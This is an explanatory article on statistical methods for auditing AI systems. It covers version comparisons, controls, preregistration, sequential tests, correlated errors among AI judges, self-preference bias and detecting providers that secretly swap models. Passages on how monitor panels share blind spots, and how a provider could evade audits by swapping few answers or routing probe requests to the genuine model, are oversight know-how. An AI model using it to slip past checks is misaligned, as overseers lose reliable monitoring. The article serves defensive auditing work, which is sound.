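This works when the auditor can replay a stored request to both versions. In a live conversation, the customer's next message depends on the last reply, so each customer can get only one version and the auditor needs a separate group of customers for each version.

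The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Allowing for this tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. In the company's audit, five requests from one angry customer are closer to one case than to five.

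Asking each question repeatedly averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the variation due to which questions the auditor picked. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third, and further repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

### When the audit finds no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the versions are equally good or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. The company's claim sets a limit of two points, so the auditor has to show that the rise is smaller than that. Kaplan's method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, and see how far from zero it extends.

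Suppose the February version fails on 2% and the updated one on 2.3%. With 1,140 requests each, the interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.3 points, which supports the claim. With 200 each, it runs from about −2.1 to +2.7. Neither result is significant, but the smaller audit can't exclude the rise the company was worried about.

The same problem arises when an auditor finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, the chance of a clean run of $n$ independent cases is $(1-\pi)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets this equal to 5% and solves for $\pi$:

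$$\pi = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit finds no failures in 300 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Doctors call this limit, 3/n for n clean cases, the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it for samples above 30 and asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. An auditor who knows the checker's miss rate can adjust the limit to account for missed failures. If the checker misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 2% after 300 clean cases.

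### Testing the method before trusting it

Comparing the reference with itself is a negative control, and repeating it shows the method's false alarm rate.

A reseller of access to AI models may secretly substitute a cheaper one. To detect this, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks for obscure facts on which the genuine model tends to repeat the same answer, right or wrong. The four genuine models it examined closely matched their own stored answers only 84% to 93% of the time, so an auditor who expected a perfect match would accuse every honest reseller. *KBF* therefore questions the genuine model again to estimate how often its answers differ from the stored ones, and raises an alarm only if the reseller's model differs from them clearly more often.

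The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have benefited a dishonest reseller, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But with only 16 comparisons, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper bound from the exact form of the rule of three). Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 comparisons in a row without a false alarm, which seems a reasonable standard to meet before accusing someone of fraud.

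Kaplan ran more self-comparisons. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered the same questions twice, and for one of the traits tested, the method wrongly reported a difference in two of the 40. That matches the intended false positive rate of 5%, although a method with a true rate of 10% would produce two or fewer errors about one time in five.

A self-comparison has to include every source of variation in the real comparison. Kaplan found that the unmodified model's results could differ by up to about three points between servers. If the auditor compares February with February on one server in one afternoon, and then February with March on two servers a month apart, the measured false alarm rate will be too low.

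The auditor should also run a positive control. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ran both kinds of control in *Model Equality Testing*. They compared samples from a genuine model with each other 1,000 times to measure how much they differ by chance. Then they altered the model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely or adding a hidden statistical pattern to its text. With about ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The rate was much lower for the mildest loss of precision, so a clean result is only weak evidence that this change is absent.

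Kaplan's planted faults show how a positive control can mislead. With the model's step-by-step reasoning on, training on entirely harmful medical advice made its answers clearly more self-interested, by 12 points. Training on 75% harmful advice shifted them by about one point, too little to detect. With reasoning off, however, the same 75% model's answers had shifted by 30 points. An auditor who planted only the strongest fault and tested only the usual setting, with reasoning on, would have concluded that the method worked.

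It is better to plant a fault of about the smallest size that matters, in every setting that customers use. The company's auditor could replace correct February answers with wrong ones in another 2% of requests, then give the readers the original and altered sets without saying which is which. At 80% power, the method should miss the planted fault one time in five, so the auditor has to repeat the test before concluding from a miss that the method is flawed.

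### Registering the plan

Vaccaro shows how much freedom an experimenter has by testing language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The 2,430 versions of the experiment varied the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Someone who reported only a few chosen versions could make any of these results look well supported.

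Preregistration means committing to the plan before collecting the data, preferably in a public registry. The auditor specifies the main outcome, the number of cases, the statistical test and the result that would count against the system. The auditor also specifies how to treat refusals and garbled answers, which are easy to drop later if they spoil the result. Choosing the main outcome in advance matters because an auditor who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

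Auditors can explore first if the final test uses fresh cases. Kaplan tried seven traits in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the two that had changed most. On one, the drop shrank from 18 points to 12, as expected when a trait is picked because its result was large. The International Network likewise tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another.

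One objection to registration is that an AI experiment can cost a dollar and take half a minute, so an auditor can run it first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, and asks researchers to disclose every pilot run, but a dishonest researcher can leave some out.

A better answer is to register a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this on 25 March 2026. It fixed the analysis and the rules for which future models would qualify, then applied that analysis to six models released later. The company's auditor could do the same for the assistant's next update. Readers of an audit should check for such a commitment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes a question about whether there was a publicly verifiable plan before the evaluation.

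### Looking at the results early

Suppose an auditor plans to send 1,140 requests per version, but checks for significance along the way and stops at the first significant result. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and twenty raise it to about 25%. If the auditor kept checking forever, a false alarm would be certain.

The simplest remedy is not to look at the results until the audit is complete. Waiting can waste experts' time when they have to grade every answer, and can be harmful when the system is failing badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that let the auditor look after every case, stop at any time and choose the next kind of case based on the results so far.

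These tests work like a series of bets. Suppose the company claims that the assistant succeeds at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of requests, and the auditor suspects that the true figure for some group is 70%. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies it after each case by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\text{success: } \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.78 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3$$

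If the success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the success rate is higher, the auditor can expect to lose. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with £1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The auditor can therefore reject the company's claim whenever they reach £20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

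Four failures and five successes would be enough, since they turn £1 into about £23. If the true success rate is 70%, the auditor should need about 20 cases. However, this flexibility can mean testing more cases than an ordinary test would require. Two failures in the first two cases have only a 1 in 100 chance under the company's claim, which would be significant in an ordinary test, but the auditor has only £9 and must continue. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains why ordinary significance levels fail here, while these winnings can be multiplied from one look to the next.

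The auditor may move from refunds to deliveries after a few failures, but must choose the group before seeing the next result and draw the case from that group at random. The auditor may not pick a request already known to have gone wrong. The groups must also be reasonably large. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, each had to contain at least 5% of all cases.

One experiment audited an AI system that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but in some categories agreement was as low as 58%. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 cases.

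A pass in such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues run a second bet, against the auditor's claim that they can find a weak group within a fixed number of cases. If that bet wins, the system passes. They prove that no valid test can usefully settle this question before the auditor has examined that many cases, because the auditor might still find a weak group. They also prove that as the number grows, a pass comes to mean that the system has no weak group, but only if the auditor's search is sure to eventually find one if it exists. In the simulations, auditors with poor search plans often passed faulty systems.

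The method also can't estimate how often the assistant fails overall, because the auditor deliberately looked for failures. The company still needs its random sample of requests to estimate that rate.

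## Measuring whether two checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. An auditor can measure this overlap as the correlation between the two checkers' misses.

### The chance that both miss a fault

Take a set of real faults, of which checker A misses a share $p_A$ and checker B a share $p_B$. If their misses are independent, both miss a share $p_A p_B$. Any excess over that product is the covariance of the misses. To get the correlation $\rho$, divide the covariance by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no event of probability $p$ are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

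$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Rearranging gives the chance that a fault escapes both:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Suppose each checker misses 10% of 1,000 faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 of the same faults. If the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is 0.44, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.0496, so both miss about 50. At $\rho = 1$, they miss the same 100 faults, and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

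Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) calculated the 0.44 figure in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* from a report that nine AI judges amounted to roughly two independent votes.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

If $n$ checkers have the same miss rate and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent checkers. The panel is therefore about as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

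$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, even a thousand checkers are worth no more than two.

The study of nine judges is Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges came from seven model families. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so

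$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the vote did worse than the best judge. (Of course, nobody knows which judge is best without labels.)

The judges' shared mistakes weren't limited to ambiguous sentences, where a judge who sides with 45 people against 55 may not have made a mistake at all. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 1.99, and $\rho$ was 0.44.

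Using judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. The human labellers were also correlated, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labellers.

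### When adding checkers stops helping

The three checkers that had all learned the old refund policy were an example of common-mode failure. Reliability engineers model it by supposing that, with probability $\gamma$, a shared cause makes every checker miss a fault. Otherwise each checker misses it independently, with probability $q$. The chance that a fault escapes $k$ checkers is then

$$P(\text{all miss}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^k$$

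Adding checkers shrinks the second term quickly but does not change the first. With 10% miss rates and $\rho = 0.44$, $\gamma$ is about 0.047, so about 47 of 1,000 faults escape no matter how many such checkers are used. Pairing one of these checkers with an unrelated checker that misses 40% of faults would work better, because only 40 of 1,000 faults would escape both.

In this example, shared causes account for nearly half of each checker's misses. Engineers call this share the beta factor. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the expected beta factor under the safety standard IEC 61508 is only about 0.5% to 5% for electronics with deliberately different designs.

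### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers had already used N-version programming to make software safer. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. This provides the claimed reliability only if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

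Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

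Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from Irvine, California, failed on all of the same cases. Since the Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, chance would have produced less than one joint failure. Yet $\rho$ for this pair is only 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other cases. When two checkers have different miss rates, $\rho$ can't reach 1, even if one checker misses only cases that the other also misses.

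Several students made the same mistakes in geometry. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

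Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

### Hard cases defeat everyone

Two checkers can overlap even if they share nothing, because some faults are harder to spot than others. In the theory that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software, each fault has a difficulty $\theta$, the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses it. Two checkers work independently on any one fault, so both miss it with probability $\theta^2$. Averaged over all faults, that becomes

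$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is positive whenever difficulty varies. Suppose two checkers each miss 4% of 900 easy faults and 64% of 100 hard ones. Each misses 100 faults in total, but on average they have 42 misses in common, compared with the 10 that independence predicts.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. Their formula replaces the variance with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which is small if the faults that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The covariance can be negative, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. This result is the best argument for choosing checkers that work differently.

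Even when $\rho$ is the same, the number of faults that escape every checker depends on whether the checkers' misses overlap because of shared causes or because some faults are harder to catch than others. The table gives this number out of 1,000 faults when each checker misses 10%. In the last two columns, $\rho$ is 0.44. In the last column, difficulty varies smoothly between faults, following a beta distribution.

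| Checkers | Independent | Shared causes | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 47 | 32 |
| 10 | almost none | 47 | 9 |

The last two columns are identical for two checkers, so an auditor can't tell from data on pairs whether adding more checkers of the same kind will help. To find out, the auditor has to count how often three or more checkers miss the same fault.

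### Errors that language models share

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write software. Of 69 attempts at the original specification, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language did not protect against shared failures. Shape of Code counts 426 among the Pascal programs (6 expected under independence), 424 among the Python programs (57 expected) and 424 among the Rust programs (6 expected).

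Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had attributed none of the shared failures they examined to that same specification. If a passage is ambiguous, the reference program may implement a different interpretation from the other programs, and some "failures" would then be differences in interpretation.

Voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

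Models' mistakes also overlap outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. On those questions, pairs in the larger group chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choices would match 13% of the time. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

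Some wrong answers are tempting, so this overlap doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same source. For an auditor who uses one model to check another, the overlap is equally bad whatever its cause. Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their makers and designs differed. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

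A majority vote among models that make the same mistakes can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better answer in the same 400 pairs:

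| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | $\rho$ | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges made few mistakes, but they tended to make the same ones. Each made only about 32 errors, so the estimate of $\rho$ is rough (0.42 to 0.68). The errors of strong and weak judges were barely correlated (about 0.07), which is why the panel of eleven has a much higher effective number. Even so, the three strong judges voted more accurately than all eleven. The effective number measures how much the judges on a panel repeat one another, so a panel with a high effective number can still be inaccurate.

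A low average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Some judges have a strong position bias, meaning they tend to favour whichever answer comes first or second. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on pairs where these judges had backed the losing side. The majority became less reliable, yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent.

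### Judges that favour their own text

An AI judge may also overrate answers it wrote itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reported a significant bias of this kind in GPT-4 and suggested that it arises because judges give higher marks to text they would have been likely to write.

A judge that often picks its own answers may write better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known, and found that much of the preference in capable models was justified by better answers. For questions without a known answer, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted outside judgement of that answer.

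Another control is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

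Counting wins would have given quite different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its bias was 0.97 places. The smaller Qwen model ranked its own answer above only 19% of its rivals, but the other judges ranked it even lower.

Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. The doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whose rankings come closer to good medicine.

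The bias extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used the same control on four model families and found that each family's own judge supported its answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. When the paper instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, Qwen seemed to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mostly because Qwen wrote better answers. Allowing for how predictable the judge found each text reduced the effect by 61%, which fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it.

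In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one. They then repeated the test with the same judge, replacing its answer with another model's equally bad answer. On one general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, but it also voted for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Only the difference, 19 points, counts as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

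These judges favored their own wrong answers mostly because they failed to recognize the errors, and they accepted another model's wrong answers nearly as often. An auditor who uses a judge from a different company removes the self-preference but may still get most of the same mistakes.

### Measuring the overlap in an audit

Suppose two AI judges from different makers read the invented company's answers. To measure how often both judges miss the same bad answers, the auditor needs bad answers that were identified without relying on either judge. For example, staff could compare promised refunds with bank records and read the answers without seeing either judge's verdict. The sample must include answers that both judges passed, because investigating only their disagreements would find no joint misses.

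Suppose this produces 200 bad answers:

| | B misses | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 12 | 18 |
| **A catches** | 18 | 152 |

Each judge misses 30 of the 200, or 15%. Independence predicts 4.5 joint misses and there are 12, so

$$\rho = \frac{0.06 - 0.15^2}{0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 0.29$$

The auditor can estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, as Kohli did. A computer draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculates $\rho$, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, here roughly 0.12 to 0.47. The judges' mistakes almost certainly overlap, but the overlap could be slight or serious.

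Kohli found that the effective number stabilizes after about 200 items. But those judges were wrong on about a third of the items, so 200 items contained over 60 errors per judge. If 2% of the assistant's answers are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four bad answers. To get more, the auditor can label a larger share of the flagged answers than of the rest and weight the results to correct for this, or plant known faults, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. A second table, for good answers, shows whether the judges wrongly flag the same ones.

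An auditor with a large panel and few labels can still look for groups of judges that tend to make the same errors. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for finding such groups from the verdicts alone. The method assumes that the groups are independent of one another, so it can't detect an error that every judge shares.

The auditor should then read the 12 answers that both judges missed, because the right addition depends on what they have in common:

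- **A different model** makes sense if the joint misses are few and look like unrelated slips. It should come from another maker and preferably have a different level of ability. It will still share much of its training text with the assistant, and probably the company's instructions and records too.
- **A deterministic check** is a fixed program, such as one that compares every promised refund with the payment ledger. It is the best choice if most of the 12 break a rule that someone can write down. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who treat shared components as one of three parts of an auditor's independence, point out that it has no training in common with an AI system but may read the same incomplete records. Whoever wrote it may also have misunderstood the rule in the same way as whoever set up the assistant. And it ignores everything it wasn't written to check.
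- **A person** is the best choice if the misses depend on judgement, such as whether a polite answer dodged the question. People share none of the assistant's software, but they may find the same cases hard and work from the same ambiguous policy. If they see the AI's verdict first, they may also follow it.

Before paying for any of these, the auditor can try the candidates on new cases that both judges missed. A candidate that catches nine of 12 such cases is more useful than one that catches three, even if it is less accurate overall.

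## Testing a deployed model against a reference copy

An auditor who wants another maker's model as a second checker usually has to rent it from an online service, and a company may rent its assistant the same way. Suppose the company chose one of the Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta publishes for anyone to download, and pays a hosting provider to run it. The published safety tests the company read before choosing are weak evidence about its assistant if the provider runs something other than the published model.

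Providers can save money by storing the weights less precisely or by quietly serving a smaller model. They also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing its most likely words. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, although the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

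A deployed model and a downloaded copy of the published model can answer the same question differently even if they are identical. Models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and most services pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, but answers can still vary because computers round their sums, and the order of addition, which affects the rounding, depends on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers.

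The auditor has to collect many answers from both the deployed model and the reference copy, then test whether the two sets differ more than two sets from a single copy would.

### Model Equality Testing

The test that Gao and colleagues designed for this has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. In their simulations they drew 25 random snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one. The company could use its own refund requests.
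2. Collect several answers to each prompt from the published model (the reference) and from the service, with the same settings. Ten answers to each of 25 prompts make 250 from each source.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token. This count is the Hamming kernel. Repeat it for every such pair.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average count within the reference answers, plus the average within the service's answers, minus twice the average between the two sets.
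5. Shuffle all the answers, deal them into two new groups and calculate the statistic again. After many shuffles, the share that score at least as high as the original grouping is the p-value. This is a permutation test.

If the service runs the same model, its answers resemble the reference answers about as much as they resemble one another, and the statistic is close to zero.

A case with one prompt and four answers is small enough to work by hand. Each letter is a token. The reference answers ABC and ABD, and the service answers AXC and AXD. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. The four pairs that mix the sources match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The statistic is therefore

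$$2 + 2 - 2 \times 1.5 = 1$$

There are only three ways to deal four answers into two pairs:

| One group | Other group | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABD | AXC, AXD | 1 (the original) |
| ABC, AXC | ABD, AXD | 1 |
| ABC, AXD | ABD, AXC | −2 |

Two of the three groupings score as high as the original, so the p-value is 2/3. The service always put X second and the reference never did, but the answers divide just as neatly by their last letter. With only three groupings, the p-value can't fall below 1/3, so no set of four answers could have shown a significant difference. On a single prompt, the auditor needs at least four answers from each source to get below 5%. Eight answers divide into two equal groups in 35 ways, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/35, or about 3%.

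The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it misses some differences between models. Suppose one model answers AB or XY equally often and another answers AY or XB equally often. Each letter appears equally often in each position, so the Hamming kernel can't distinguish the two models, however many samples are taken. A kernel that counts only identical answers can detect such differences with enough samples. But two long answers are almost never identical, so a sample of ordinary size contains no matches to count. Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel because it works with few samples.

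### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

The test's median power was 77.4%, but its power varied widely. When Gao and colleagues stored the weights of the large Llama-3.1 model in eight bits per number, the test detected the change every time. With the small Llama-3.1 model, it detected the change 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate of 5%.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint being one model at one provider) from nine companies, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. The dearest audit cost 93 cents. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed both from the full-precision model and from a common half-precision version. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its copy of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's passed every test. (Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together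 AI, as the paper discloses.)

These results are out of date because providers have since changed their models and software. They also don't show what the 11 endpoints were running, or whether anyone meant to mislead customers.

### Swapping only some of the answers

A provider that wants to save money without being caught can send one request in ten to a cheaper model. Model Equality Testing has much more trouble detecting this than a complete swap. Its statistic is a squared distance, so substituting 10% of the responses produces an expected statistic only 1% as large as a complete swap would.

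It is more efficient to look for single answers that the claimed model would almost never give. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or strings, which language models are bad at producing. Each has habits, and some strings are typical of one model and very rare from another. Suppose the substitute gives such a telltale answer with probability $q$ and handles a share $\epsilon$ of requests. To keep the chance of seeing no telltale answer below $\delta$, the auditor needs

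$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\, q}$$

requests. With $\epsilon$ = 10%, $q$ = 80% and $\delta$ = 5%, that is 38, and if the provider swaps half as many answers, it is twice as many. The claimed model must hardly ever give such answers itself. To keep false alarms below 5% over 38 requests, it may do so at most about once in 760 answers. Closely related models rarely differ that cleanly, and for them the number of requests grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the share quadruples the work.

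The auditor can measure $q$ in a small pilot on models whose identity is known, and use it to set the number of requests before contacting the suspect service. Zhang and colleagues imitated a cheating provider by mixing real answers from 17 commercial models. For the 218 of 272 model pairs that they had judged distinguishable beforehand, they detected a 30% swap 85% of the time with 80 requests, and falsely flagged 1.7% of honest cases.

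The same count gives an estimate of how much the provider swaps. If the claimed model gives telltale answers 2% of the time, the substitute 80% and the service 25.4%, the substitute's share is

$$\frac{25.4 - 2}{80 - 2} = 30\%$$

An auditor who doesn't know which model the substitute is can calculate only a minimum share.

Requests for random digits are conspicuous, though, so a provider could recognise them and send them to the genuine model. The obscure factual questions that Fang and colleagues use look more like ordinary traffic, and an auditor can keep generating new ones. In simulations, two rounds of questions detected a cheaper substitute model 95% of the time once it handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. The method would probably miss a provider that substitutes only 5% of answers.

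### Accusing an honest provider

Many honest providers also change a model's answers by putting a system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer doesn't see, in front of each message. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the system prompt on five open models. When the prompt was a single space, Model Equality Testing still reported a different model in three of the five cases. Over three system prompts and five models, it raised false alarms in 10 of 15 cases, and a rival test that ranks answers by their probability raised them in 8.

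Fang and colleagues saw the same thing. In plain repeat tests on 16 models, Model Equality Testing raised one false alarm. When the service could add role instructions, change the temperature or supply background documents, the test raised 29 false alarms in 30 trials, while their own method raised none. The test correctly detected that the answers had changed, but these count as false alarms because the auditor wanted to know whether the model had changed.

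Wang and colleagues get closer to that question by testing which tools a model picks. They offer it several equally suitable tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending a message, and repeat each of 20 such choices 50 times. The preferences come from training, and a short system prompt seldom changes them. The method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt cases. It is weaker against partial swaps, and missed one in which GPT-4o answered half of the requests and a smaller version of it answered the rest.

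Billing data can reveal a hidden prompt directly. Providers report how many tokens each request contained, and an auditor with the published model can compare that number with the token count of the message they sent. Any persistent surplus is text that the provider added. Wang and colleagues found that the counts at 44% of 75 endpoints didn't fit the model's official format. They then audited nine endpoints, five of which showed extra tokens. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, while the tool test rejected only the one with the largest surplus, 25 tokens. Outsiders can't tell which test was right because the providers don't disclose what they run.

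### Allowing for a range of legitimate deployments

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same open model, and could tell the two apart in 14 of 15 pairs. So if an auditor treats one copy as the standard, almost every provider will fail.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, conclude that the reference has to be a range of legitimate deployments. The auditor lists legitimate ways to run the claimed model, then tests the hypothesis that the service runs it in one of those ways. The paper lists 16 to 19 for each test, covering different temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens, penalties for repeating words, a default system prompt and less precise weights.

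Their audit uses the published model to calculate how improbable each of the service's answers is. It then finds the one temperature at which the batch as a whole looks normal, because most honest changes shift all the answers together. Finally it counts the answers that still lie more than three standard deviations out. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits for each entry on the list, finds the count $K$ that only 5% of them exceed, and takes the largest of these counts:

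$$\tau = \max_{c}\; q_{0.95}(K \mid c)$$

Suppose an auditor simulates audits of an honest service, each covering 200 answers. With the default settings, there are rarely more than three odd answers, but with a repetition penalty there are sometimes seven, so the auditor sets the threshold at seven. A service with six odd answers then passes, whereas an auditor who had simulated only the default settings would have accused it.

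The developer of Qwen3.8-27B runs the model with a penalty on repetition. When Mei and colleagues left penalties off the list, their audit flagged the developer's own service 27% of the time on short answers, compared with 3.5% when penalties were on the list.

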